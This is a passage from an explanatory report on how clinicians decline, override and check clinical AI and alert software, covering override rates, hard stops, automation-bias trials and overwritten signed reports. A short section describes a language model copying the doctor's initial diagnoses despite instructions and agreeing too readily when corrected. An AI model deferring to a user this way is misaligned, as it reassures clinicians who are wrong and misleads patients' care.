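Managers at the clinics coached staff and tracked ignored alerts. This was a reasonable response to the deaths, but a clinician who knows her manager is counting may accept an alert she disagrees with. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston says the later trial showed that AI could be introduced without undermining clinician autonomy. Whether tracking undermines autonomy would depend on how managers use the count. They could check whether the ignored alerts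 were correct before speaking to the clinician.

### What an override rate can show

Medication alerts, which warn prescribers about interactions, allergies or doses, provide the longest record of how clinicians respond to software. Most use fixed rules and predate today's AI. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Reviewers in those studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

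Clinicians override some alerts because they receive so many. At two Saudi hospitals, every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients produced 323 alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts, including those for outpatients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that alert fatigue can make overriding a habit. A clinician who clicks "override" out of habit is no longer making a decision each time.

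Clinicians are right to override some alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder about hospital patients' medications that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another alert prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis, such as depression, even if the diagnosis was unrelated to the current admission. The alert window gave nurses no way to act on it. If every nurse dismisses an alert like this, the hospital should repair or remove it.

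Overrides can also reflect knowledge of the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and only about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of alerts, compared with 4% in emergency care, although the emergency figure is based on only 75 alerts. This difference may come from the patients each department saw rather than how careful its clinicians were.

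Judging whether an override was appropriate is also difficult. Two studies in the review by Poly and colleagues, both covering 2009 to 2011, each found that clinicians overrode about 60% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 12% of these overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other. The 68% comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, in practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts. Differences in the alerts, the sampling and the reviewers' criteria could all have contributed to the gap.

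Inappropriate overrides do harm patients. All five of the reviewed studies that looked at adverse drug effects reported more of them after such overrides. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

Learned models seem to have lower override rates, though the evidence is thin. A March 2026 review of 50 studies, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, found only four that reported the rate, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Better alerts or more trusting clinicians could explain the lower rates. Override rates also leave out doctors who never open the tool, and in the six studies that reported use, clinicians used the systems in only 45% to 89% of eligible cases.

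In the ear study, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where it differed from their own. Their final answers were correct 96% of the time when they accepted it, compared with 32% when they rejected it. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that clinicians considered the AI's advice, because clinicians who clicked "accept" without looking would have an even higher one. To find out whether they are judging the advice, a hospital has to know whether they reject it more often when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice on purpose.

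The number of overrides depends on how an override is defined. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors dropped an order when an alert appeared and entered it again later, so it counted the same prescription within 48 hours as an override. A system that logged only the first click would have counted these alerts as accepted.

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) recommends calculating override rates separately by ward, seniority and profession, because a specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may have different problems. It also proposes an alert budget, a limit on expected alerts per clinician per shift that the hospital sets before turning the system on. Someone should also check a sample of cases, including those in which the clinician accepted the advice.

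### When the software blocks the order

Harmful overrides give hospitals a reason to remove the option to override. A soft stop lets the user proceed, sometimes after giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the action. Some sources use "hard stop" more broadly. Samal and colleagues use it for their blood pressure alert because doctors had to respond to it, although they could override it themselves. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also uses the term for some blocks that a user can lift by consulting an expert.

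Blocking changes what gets prescribed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions flagged by a rule-based system at a Shanghai hospital. Simple reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions, and warnings that required a revision or a reason stopped 54%. Mandatory alerts, which doctors could pass only by revising the prescription, stopped 97%. The hospital used different alert levels for different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the block, and it doesn't show that patients were better off.

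A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals provides the best evidence on the harm blocking can cause. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some prescribed the combination anyway.

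The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to continue with the phone calls or to get a nearly hard stop with new rules for passing it. Clinicians who met the stop could call the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

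Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the alert would have appeared. The ethics board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians. After six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the alert group had not received treatment when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, says that none of the four patients was harmed.

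The trial's measure of success did not distinguish good refusals from bad ones. If a clinician gave up on an antibiotic her patient urgently needed, that counted as the desired response. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled because of the combination. The alert's effect also declined after the first three months, although the groups still differed at the end.

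There is still a good case for a hard stop when an order is clearly a grave error and the freedom to override would have no clinical use. Vincristine, a chemotherapy drug given into a vein, is usually fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine, and no patient needs it there. With only a soft stop, a tired doctor might dismiss the warning out of habit, and the patient could die.

Few errors are that clear, and even prescribing a drug to someone with a recorded allergy can be appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of overrides of allergy alerts appropriate. Often the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and some allergy records were wrong. If the GP signs the note with the invented penicillin allergy, a hard stop could later keep the patient from getting penicillin she needs.

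Learned models are even less suited to hard stops, because they estimate probabilities. If six out of seven sepsis alerts are false, forcing staff to act on every alert would lead to six unnecessary treatments for each patient helped.

When a hospital blocks an action, it should usually let the clinician at the bedside override the block immediately in an emergency, even for reasons the designers did not foresee, and have a colleague review the case soon afterwards. In Philadelphia, the only general override required a phone call to the pharmacy. The Shanghai system limits the wait for a pharmacist at its warning level. If a pharmacist is online and the doctor has given a reason, the prescription goes ahead when the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds. About a fifth of the pharmacist reviews timed out. This keeps waits short for patients, but a prescription can go ahead without review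 because a busy pharmacist didn't notice it.

Monitoring matters as much as giving clinicians a way to decline a recommendation. The Philadelphia researchers found the delayed treatments because they looked for them every month, whereas a hospital that tracked only the number of dangerous combinations would have considered the result a success.

### Switching the system off

A clinician sometimes needs to decline a system's future outputs too. A dying patient who has chosen comfort care may keep setting off sepsis alerts that nobody intends to act on. The nurse should be able to turn them off for this patient and keep them on for the rest of the ward. The screen should show who turned them off and when they will resume, or the night nurse may assume from the lack of alerts that the patient is doing well.

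The same problem arises when the whole system stops. If AI Consult loses its connection and the last green tick stays on the screen, a clinician who then prescribes the wrong dose could believe that the software has checked it. A safe state would replace the tick with a notice that the check is unavailable. A radiology worklist could return to the order in which scans arrived, with doctors' urgent requests at the top, and show that the AI is no longer sorting it.

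### Outputs that are hard or impossible to decline

A radiologist can decline a reordered worklist only if she knows what the software has changed. The list could show each scan's arrival time and AI priority, with a button to restore the original order. She could then reject the ranking easily, but to judge whether it was right she would have to open every scan, and the ranking would save her no time. A maximum waiting time that the AI can't extend would at least limit the delay for a patient whose bleed it missed.

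Some scanners collect fewer measurements to save time, and an AI model fills in the rest to reconstruct the image. If the scanner has collected enough data for a conventional image, the software can offer both versions and the radiologist can choose. If it hasn't, declining the AI's version means scanning the patient again, so the hospital effectively made the choice when it set the scanning protocol.

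The French draft guidance treats AI that improves an image's resolution as "technical", and Renner and colleagues generally see no need to inform individual patients about it. That may be reasonable for patients, who could do little with the information, but the radiologist needs a label on the image so that she can ask whether a faint line came from the patient or the model.

Clinicians can't decline an output they never see, such as the sepsis model's scores below the alert threshold. Attempts to reduce alert fatigue may hide more outputs. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) tests a second model that hides the first model's weaker predictions. Its results depend on simulated clinicians, who in one version always accept the AI's prediction for elderly or severely ill patients and accept it 20% of the time for others.

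Filtering could give clinicians more time for the alerts that remain, but it could also hide a correct one. *Beyond Human Error* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on AI-filtered alerts comes from simulations, and calls for trials to show that filtering is as safe as showing every alert. Until then, a hospital could let clinicians open the list of hidden alerts and have someone check a sample. Renner and colleagues set similar conditions for any future screening programme in which no professional reviews the cases AI has cleared, including an agreed limit on missed cases and regular checks of the number missed. Clinicians should also have a say in which alerts the hospital hides.

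## Whether clinicians reject wrong advice, and designs that help them

Researchers test whether clinicians reject wrong AI outputs more often than correct ones by comparing their decisions with and without AI. Some researchers deliberately add errors to the output. Most of these experiments use stored images or written cases, so a wrong answer harms nobody.

### The two switching rates

Suppose the emergency doctor reads a wrist X-ray alone and correctly sees no fracture. The detector then draws a box around a harmless line, and she changes her answer. The harmful switching rate is how often clinicians adopt the AI's wrong output after being right on their own, and a high rate indicates over-reliance. The helpful switching rate is how often they adopt the AI's right output after being wrong on their own, and a low rate indicates under-reliance.

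Overall accuracy combines the effects of both rates, so it doesn't reveal either one. For example, two departments might each read 1,000 wrist X-rays with the same detector. In each department, only the detector is right in 100 cases, and only the doctor is right in 50. Doctors in the first department switch to the detector's answer in 90 of the 100 cases and 40 of the 50, so they finish with 50 more correct answers than they would have had alone. Doctors in the second department switch in 60 of the 100 cases and 10 of the 50, and they also gain 50.

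The difference between the departments matters if the detector gets worse. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the number of cases in which only the doctor is right rises from 50 to 150. If the doctors switch at the same rates as before, the first department gets 30 fewer cases right than it would without the detector, while the second still gets 30 more right.

As long as clinicians change their answers only when they and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the relationship is:

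*Accuracy with AI = accuracy alone + (share of cases where only the AI is right × helpful switching rate) − (share of cases where only the clinician is right × harmful switching rate)*

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates. They asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After choosing an answer, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, a system that uses a large language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and cites passages from medical texts. The physicians rated how well each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

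The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. When only CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). When only the physician was right, they gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 decisions (35%). The 35% comes from so few decisions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without seeing CORA, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look.

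A harmful switching rate can also look tiny if researchers include cases where the AI was right in the denominator. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed lung tissue with and without AI. They made an error by adopting a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so they made this error in at least 10% of the observations where it was possible.

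### Wrong suggestions on medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment with planted errors. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

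| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't give a harmful switching rate, because they don't show which of the 12 mammograms each radiologist would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

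People who read mammograms may find it easier to dismiss a false mark than to notice a cancer that the AI left unmarked. In an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, ten readers worked without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less closely when using the tool.

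However, when the tool wrongly marked a healthy breast, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% without AI. The test contained only 14 cases of each kind, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

An older experiment, described by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also found that when software missed a cancer, readers using it were more likely to miss the cancer than readers without it. In such cases, readers using early detection software recognised cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group without the software. A reject button can't prevent these errors of omission, because the software gives the reader nothing to reject.

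### Faulty advice from language models

Recent trials have tested whether doctors catch errors in a language model's fluent text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

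The physicians who received only error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with faulty recommendations. If those three account for the whole difference, the effect in them was about twice the average difference.

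The training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial can't show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given faulty recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

### When clinicians reject correct advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, or rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm, as the opposite of automation bias. Either can harm patients. For example, a doctor might send home a patient with a fracture because she dismissed a detector's correct mark, or because she trusted the detector when it missed the fracture.

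In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 (36%) of the 171 decisions in which CORA had the right one. This rate is almost the same as the harmful switching rate, but because CORA was usually right, under-reliance left more wrong answers in place than over-reliance added (61 versus 17).

In the ear study, too, clinicians were usually wrong when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. The red alerts that clinicians ignored in the Kenyan clinics may be an example of under-reliance in real care.

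A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* noted that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software, which could make them sceptical of newer AI systems.

Measures against automation bias can therefore backfire. Suppose the second of the two imagined departments displays "AI can be wrong" above every finding, and its doctors become half as likely to switch in either direction. They now make 5 harmful switches instead of 10, but 30 helpful ones instead of 60, so the detector's net benefit falls from 50 extra correct answers to 25. If a trial reported only the harmful switches, the warning would look like a success.

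The right balance between following and rejecting advice depends on how each error affects the patient. If the AI flags a possible brain bleed, following a false alarm may mean an extra look at the scan, while rejecting a correct warning may be fatal. If it recommends surgery, following wrong advice may do more harm than waiting.

### How much experience protects

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than novices. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* studied nine readers looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

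In a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from lead author Orson Xu's university department, reports that physicians remained as accurate as before even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they know, while others may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

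These physicians did better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, who rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The tasks, AI systems and kinds of error all differed, so experience may not protect clinicians equally well everywhere. A hospital also can't rely on experience when a junior doctor reads X-rays alone at night. It could have a senior doctor review every case the next morning in which the junior doctor changed her answer after seeing the AI's output.

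### Deciding before seeing the output

One way to protect a clinician's judgement is to have her record it before the software shows its output, which is called the "Hound" order. Columbia DBMI reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, even physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first, particularly if it came with an explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, while the others answered first and could then revise their answer.

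Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%. This difference may be due to chance, because the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

This result is consistent with the finding about deference. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI did well on these cases, so doctors who deferred to it usually benefited. If the AI had often been wrong, the same deference could have lowered their scores. Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory, and hospitals can't use it to determine which order is safer when the software fails.

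The doctors who answered first also spent longer on each case, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 for the AI-first group, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The extra time may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis that takes ten minutes anyway, but not for a radiologist who reads a mammogram in half a minute.

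Another problem is that a language model may copy the doctor's answer if it sees that answer before producing its own, and this can reassure a doctor who is wrong. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The doctor's input influenced the output even though they had told the model to disregard it.

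*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this problem more systematically. The researchers gave language models each case alone, with an expert's suggestions, or with deliberately poor ones, and measured how many of those suggestions appeared in the output. As the title indicates, clinicians' input could push the models toward accurate or harmful recommendations.

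Software can avoid this by generating its analysis from the case alone and keeping it hidden until the doctor has recorded her answer. A separate step can then compare the two. The hospital also gets the doctor's first answer for every case, which it needs to calculate the switching rates.

Asking clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the AI's doesn't suit every tool. Nurses often don't consider sepsis until an alert prompts them, so asking for their opinion beforehand would mean asking about every patient on the ward. A GP who wrote her own note before opening the AI's draft would no longer need the draft.

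### Showing the output only on request

If the software shows its output only on request, the clinician loses no time on cases where she doesn't want help. The doctors in the Pakistani trial could likewise choose whether to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group given planted errors still scored much lower.

Letting doctors choose whether to see the advice is therefore weak protection against a wrong answer, because they have to choose before seeing it. They are also likely to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a mistake. The trial did not compare advice on request with advice that appears automatically, so advice on request may still be safer.

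### Making clinicians stop and check

Software can also require clinicians to do something before accepting an output, such as naming a finding that doesn't fit the suggested diagnosis. This is meant to keep them from accepting it too quickly and make them look at the evidence again.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians had to rate every source CORA cited before they could revise an answer. They still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Since every physician had to rate the sources, the study can't show whether doing so reduced errors. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing designs that require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer.

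Checking sources takes time. To limit the reading, the researchers left out questions with more than five cited passages. They expected the 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, or one to two minutes each. A GP with ten-minute appointments could do this for one difficult question, but hardly for every line of a drafted note.

A lighter approach is to draw the clinician's attention to outputs that are more likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings from assessments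 by three other language models.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that changing the display can help doctors cope with faulty advice, though the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, especially if the models learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation could then make the doctor less careful.

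Hospitals could require a check only when a decision has serious consequences or when the clinician is about to abandon her recorded answer. If the check appeared with every output, clinicians would probably start to click through it, as they do with frequent alerts. It should also apply when a clinician rejects a strongly supported output, since a check that only makes accepting harder will encourage clinicians to rely on the AI too little.

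### Evidence for and against

When software gives only a conclusion, the clinician can only accept or reject it. If the software lists the findings that support and contradict each possible diagnosis, she can check them against the patient, and might reject one finding and keep the rest.

Everett and colleagues built a system that combined the doctor's diagnoses with the AI's in a table, showing who had proposed each one and summarising the evidence on both sides. Specific claims from an AI are easy to check. In one case, the AI reported that the patient had a fever, but a participant noticed that the temperature was only 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

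When the participant objected, the AI immediately agreed and thanked them for the correction. That was appropriate here, but a model that agrees too readily will also defer to a doctor who is wrong. The system also failed to show the combined table in 10% of cases where the doctor answered first. Both groups in the trial had access to the table, so comparing them doesn't show how much the table contributed.

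Doctors who had answered first then read the AI's analysis and the table, which showed them evidence on both sides. Their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases but still fell in 12.

Evidence that supports only one answer can make a wrong output more persuasive. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. A cited passage can be about the right disease without showing that the answer is correct.

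Some designs give no recommendation. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tested eight kinds of information that might help doctors treat sepsis, including unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done. One display let the doctor choose a plan and see the estimated risk that the patient would later need another drug. The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through complex cases.

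The cues influenced the physicians' thinking in different ways, such as helping them resolve contradictions or consider other treatments. Because the study looked at how physicians reasoned, it doesn't establish whether they would make fewer errors. Leaving out the verdict doesn't remove the risk of over-reliance, because a wrong risk estimate can still lead a doctor to the wrong plan. But the approach suits decisions like these, where the best treatment is often uncertain and a single recommendation could look more definite than the evidence allows.

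### Keeping the AI result on file and outlining the suspect area

A radiologist may hesitate to contradict an AI result if a colleague or a lawyer could later find it in the patient's file. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with six radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. In three of the sessions they saw results they believed came from AI, but the researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong.

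In one session, the radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI results, and in two others that it would keep them. In the last session, the display also drew a box around the suspect area whenever the AI result was "abnormal". The researchers excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story and analysed the answers of the other five. The figures below cover only the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

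| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led to many more errors in every session. The radiologists ordered fewer unneeded scans when they thought the AI results would be deleted than when they thought the results would be kept. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with a recorded AI result as legally safer. The experiment may understate this effect, because none of the participants could be sued.

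The box had the opposite pattern, with a statistically clear reduction in missed cancers but not in unneeded scans. This is surprising, because the X-rays with missed cancers had no box in any session. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, so they had more attention for images that the AI classified as normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice or familiarity with the images could also explain the improvement.

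These results come from only five radiologists and four missed-cancer cases, so they justify larger trials rather than a new hospital policy. Deleting the AI results would also make it harder to investigate errors. Boxes may add reading time. In the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie described, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

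### From test cases to patients

People behave differently in experiments than in routine work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists reading old mammograms without AI caught markedly more cancers, but also raised more false alarms, than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. The study contained far more cancers than normal screening does. With AI, the study radiologists' sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%. They took an average of 13 seconds to decide whether to flag an examination, down from 21 without AI.

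Experiments also contain many more AI errors than a good system would make. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations one group received were wrong, compared with about 2% of outputs in the lung pathology study. Participants who see frequent errors may become suspicious and reject more of them. In ordinary work, a clinician might see hundreds of correct outputs before a wrong one, and by then she may have stopped checking. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice.

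Few randomised studies have tested AI advice during live consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most trials of language models have used written cases or structured tasks. Its participants received suggestions while questioning the patient, but the consultations were simulated.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, found no sign that doctors were copying from AI. It compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

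This is reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't measure either switching rate. If the chatbot's assessment usually matched what the physician would have written anyway, the notes would look similar whether or not she had checked it. The researchers could not ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care. A hospital can instead record clinicians' first answers, wait for later tests to give a reliable diagnosis, and examine the cases in which the AI was wrong.

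### Losing the skill needed to disagree

Every design that asks a clinician to judge an AI's output assumes that she can do the task herself. If she rarely reads images without AI, she may gradually lose that ability. She would then be less likely to notice errors, even if the display is clear and she has plenty of time.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect them. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

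This study observed real care and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the decline. For example, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Doctors used to AI marks might instead have searched less carefully without them, and they might recover quickly with practice.

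The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is different from how well they rejected its errors. The two are probably connected, since a doctor who no longer notices growths herself will not notice when the AI misses one. But no one has yet shown that a lower detection rate leads to a higher harmful switching rate.

Other evidence about loss of skill is mostly opinion. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* tested an interview guide on a small scale. Most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, but loss of skill emerged as one of the risks. The paper also cites a review that describes loss of skill as a gradual, long-term effect of having fewer chances to practise.

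Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, quoted by AuntMinnie, calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists. A training programme could have them read a set number of cases before they get access to AI, and after that have them record their own answer before seeing the AI's.

Qualified clinicians could also work some sessions without AI, so that they keep practising unaided and the hospital can see whether their accuracy is falling. If the AI improves detection, however, patients in those sessions may receive worse care. Using stored cases with known diagnoses instead would avoid that problem, though clinicians may read them more carefully than a normal day's scans.

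## Preventing software from overwriting a human validation

A clinician may correct an AI's mistake and sign the correction, and software may then overwrite it an hour later. By then she has usually moved on to another patient, so the people who build and configure record systems are mostly responsible for preventing this.

### What a validation consists of

After a radiologist signs a report that says "fracture", software could change its wording, its status as final, its named author, or which version other staff see.

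Software can damage one part of a clinician's validation of a report and leave the rest intact. If a program resets the report from final to draft, its wording is unchanged, but the fracture clinic may wait for a signature she has already given. If the program rewrites a sentence and leaves her name underneath, she appears to vouch for something she never read. If a new AI finding appears above her report, the report is intact, but a hurried colleague may act on the wrong conclusion.

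Protecting a validation means software can't change any of the four without a new decision by an authorised person. The protected report may still be wrong, and clinicians must be able to correct it. Software may contradict the report in a separate output. Some administrative changes are harmless. When a hospital merges two files for the same patient, the system has to attach the report to a different patient number, and nobody needs to sign it again.

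### How software displaces a signed result

In the earlier example of the emergency doctor's "no fracture" report, a new version of the detector reread stored images overnight. Renner and colleagues advise hospitals to agree with the supplier to schedule updates at night or at weekends. This disrupts care less, but few people are watching if an update goes wrong. They also recommend a test environment where necessary, which a hospital could use to confirm that a rerun doesn't overwrite signed reports.

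Delays can have the same effect, even without an update. An analysis may wait in a queue behind a hundred other scans, or stall because of a network fault, and then save its result after the doctor has signed.

Copying data between systems adds further risks. In FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records, each item, such as a report or a laboratory result, is called a resource. HL7 describes lost updates, in which two programs change the same resource and the second erases the first one's changes. An ordinary update replaces the whole resource, so a program changing one field also sends back its copy of all the others. If that copy is old, the update overwrites any newer content in those fields.

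A program may also have read only a summary of the report. HL7 warns that such partial copies are unsuitable as a basis for updates, but it lets each server accept or reject such updates.

Hospitals often connect their systems through an interface engine, a program that passes messages between them. FHIR has a trial feature that lets such an engine find a result by its laboratory number and update it, without keeping a record of where the server stored it. But an engine that resends yesterday's messages after a breakdown could overwrite today's result with yesterday's.

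A clinician may undo a colleague's edit by accepting a software suggestion based on an older version of the record. For example, software might suggest a change to a patient's care plan, and a colleague might edit the plan before the doctor clicks "accept". In 2018 a developer posting as dennispatterson raised this problem in *Managing resource contention*, a discussion of CDS Hooks, a standard for showing outside decision support inside a record system. At the time, the standard had no way to specify which version of the record a suggested update was meant for.

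Drafting software can also erase edits before anyone signs the note. The GP deletes the invented penicillin allergy from her note and then asks the software for a shorter version. If the software writes the new note from the original transcript, the allergy may come back. She may not notice, because she has already deleted it once.

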